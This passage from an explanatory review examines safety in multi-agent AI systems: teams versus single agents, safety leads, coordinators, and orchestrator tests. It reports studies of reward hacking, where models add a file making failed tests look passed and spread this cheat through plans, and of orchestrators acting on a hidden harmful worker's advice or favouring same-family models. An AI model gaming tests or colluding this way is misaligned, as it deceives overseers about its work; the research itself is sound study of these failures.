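Across the five models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 3.9 points, so these three behaviours account for 84% of the original gap. On the recommender they account for 16%, and the researchers can't rule out chance. The adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because nobody assigned them at random. Claude also knew how each run had ended when it read the transcripts, which may have influenced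 its answers despite the quotations.

### Why a safety lead did better than a group chat

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to close the gap. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the basic team's safety score, with results from the five models pooled.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
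| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The group chat let all nine agents discuss problems. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and Opus 4.7's by 16, but it made no difference for Sonnet 4.6 and slightly lowered Opus 4.6's score. Agents can raise concerns in a chat, but none of them has to run the complete program or act on what they find.

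Mutual critique, in which each programmer's part had to pass a review by a separate reviewer, another programmer, or the manager, did worse. This is probably partly because eight parts can each look correct while the assembled program sends sick patients home. That can't be the full explanation, because reviews also failed when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer could ask for changes to the part under review but had no responsibility for the rest. Telling all eight programmers that each was responsible for overall safety didn't work reliably either.

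The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the complete program and permission to change any file. Having a safety lead restored much of the testing and fixing that the basic team had neglected. For the safety document, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the task, and every programmer received them. Testing hardly increased with the document, but the programmers apparently made more cautious decisions within their own parts.

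Using both was the most reliable remedy, though it closed only about two thirds of the gap on the recommender, where the lead alone had almost no effect. On the sepsis task, using both made Mythos Preview about 25 points safer than a single agent under its ordinary instructions. This presumably raised treatment costs, since the goals conflict.

The researchers found a similar pattern when teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals got lower ethics scores than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's, and also adding a safety document raised them further. Most of the other models had smaller gaps between team and single-agent scores before these additions.

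### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users compete with each other. They compared a coordinator, one agent that receives every user's request, with a team of agents, one per user, that can message each other. The table gives results for two of the five models they tested.

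| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Team: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

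The teams failed in different ways. In the computing budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents sometimes missed an urgent patient when information had arrived in pieces. In 80% of those cases, some agent held every relevant fact, so, as with the sepsis program, knowing about a problem didn't ensure that anyone solved it. In the meal and trip tasks, the ordering agent had usually been sent the special request, but had it in view only 47–67% of the time when it placed the order.

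These results favour central coordination because the coordinator could see all the requests together and set priorities. But it did all the work itself, while an orchestrator delegates and must rely on its workers' reports. In a test closer to orchestration, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the computing-budget team to direct the others. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

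A lead didn't solve every problem. In the group orders, the researchers reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the special request. Letting only a lead place the order fixed 47% of them, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 46%. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator, which didn't get those instructions. Central coordination seems most useful when no one is setting priorities, and less useful when messages arrive too late or agents misunderstand their job.

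### What a coordinator can spread

A coordinator can appoint a safety lead, order a test of the complete product, and keep a rejected cheat from spreading to the other workers. Fugu-Ultra already isolates workers within a workflow, though for a different reason. But every worker depends on the coordinator's instructions and choices, so a mistake by the coordinator can affect them all.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta used GRPO to train small models on programming tasks with a test system that programs could fool. The models learned to cheat, for example by adding a file that makes failed tests appear as passes. The researchers then placed these models in teams with ordinary models.

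When one of the cheating models wrote the plan, about 72% of its plans contained instructions for the programmer to cheat, and honest programmers sometimes complied. Llama-3.3-70B cheated on 16% of problems when it had one attempt, and on 41% when it could retry and the planner could revise the plan after each failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 13% and 19%, and Claude Opus 5's rate never exceeded 3%. With an honest planner, every programmer's rate was 1% or less.

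Cheating also affected which models got the work. An orchestrator chose among four programmers after seeing their earlier code, test results and costs. Several orchestrators that did not cheat themselves still chose the cheating model more often than an honest version of it, because they were using the test results as a guide to quality, as they were supposed to.

In another test, four programmers worked on the same task and a separate model combined their answers. Cheats often survived in the combined answer when no honest program had passed the tests, but almost never when one had. This supports the suspicion that Vaid's unsolvable problems made cheating spread more easily than it usually would.

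Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for cheating to grow as programs pass from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent sees k earlier programs that passed, and a small share x of them are cheats. The chance that one of the k is a cheat is about kx. If an agent that sees one cheat produces its own with probability θ, and an agent that sees none passes the tests with probability u, the next share of cheats is about kxθ/u. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

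R = kθ / u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five programs in view and θ = 0.1, R is 1.25 if agents solve 40% of tasks honestly and about 0.63 if they solve 80%. Agents that are better at programming slow the spread because their honest work displaces the cheats. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the researchers estimated R at 3.4 when the cheating code included comments justifying it, and below 1 when it didn't.

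A verifier decides which programs to pass on. It multiplies R by its acceptance rate for cheats divided by its acceptance rate for honest programs, so to bring R from 3.4 to below 1, it must accept cheats less than 29% as often as honest programs. In the experiments, verifiers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers accepted more cheats when shown that a program had passed the tests, so a coordinator that assigns a check should probably withhold that result.

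A model's resistance to copying also varies with the set-up. After seeing ten of the cheating model's programs, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and Opus 5 17%, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, OpenAI's models copied the cheating while Claude resisted.

Hu and colleagues used ordinary models as orchestrators, without special training. Training with an outcome reward could make the routing problem worse. If a worker's cheats pass the test, every rollout that uses that worker gets a higher reward, and GRPO will train the orchestrator to keep choosing it. Zhang reports that a shared reward can also cause routing collapse, even when the favoured worker is only slightly better than the rest. Kimi K2.5's training needed a safeguard against spurious parallelism, which shows that trained orchestrators can learn to exploit a reward. With a reliable hidden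 test, the same training would teach the orchestrator to avoid the cheating worker.

### Safety tests of orchestrators

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests the orchestrator's judgement in a system where GPT-5 plans a task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries it out on a computer screen. On 80 tasks that had previously led to unsafe results, GPT-5 refused 15 when it had to delegate each task as a whole, but only 5 when it delegated in small steps. The danger is easier to recognise when the orchestrator writes out the whole job, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money. A worker that receives only one small step has even less chance of recognising it.

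The largest test is TrustFork, which Mao, Qian and colleagues ran on eight orchestrators in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026). Each orchestrator directed four workers, one of which had a hidden harmful goal. On average, the orchestrators still acted on the harmful worker's advice 72% of the time when another worker contradicted it. Adoption of unsafe advice fell from 64% when the orchestrator chose how many workers to consult to 34% when it consulted all four. The harm spread in 13% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its course before the first action, compared with 57% when it did so afterwards.

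TrustFork also adds to the evidence that models favour other models from their own family. When Mao and colleagues reversed the labels showing which workers belonged to the orchestrator's family, the orchestrator obtained the harmful worker's response in 75% of tasks, up from 26%. In the examples they give, the set of workers changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole increase. Of the three defences they tried, hiding the workers' identities helped most consistently. Proving that the identities were genuine increased the harm, probably because it made the harmful worker more credible.

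Two of the eight orchestrators were Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6, and Moonshot AI trained K2.6 with PARL to direct subagents. In the same harness, K2.6 acted on the contradicted advice in 100% of cases and K3 in 92%, compared with 49% for GPT-5.6-Sol. But the two Kimi models had the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task. The percentages may rest on few runs, since Mao and colleagues count only 760 cases of this failure among 27,826 valid runs, spread over 16 combinations of model and harness.

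These results can't show how orchestration training affects safety, because the Kimi models differ from the others in many ways and weren't running in Agent Swarm. A direct test would compare one model before and after orchestration training, with the same workers each time, including one that cheats. Orchestrator-8B and its base model, Qwen3-8B, would suit this test well because the weights of both are public.
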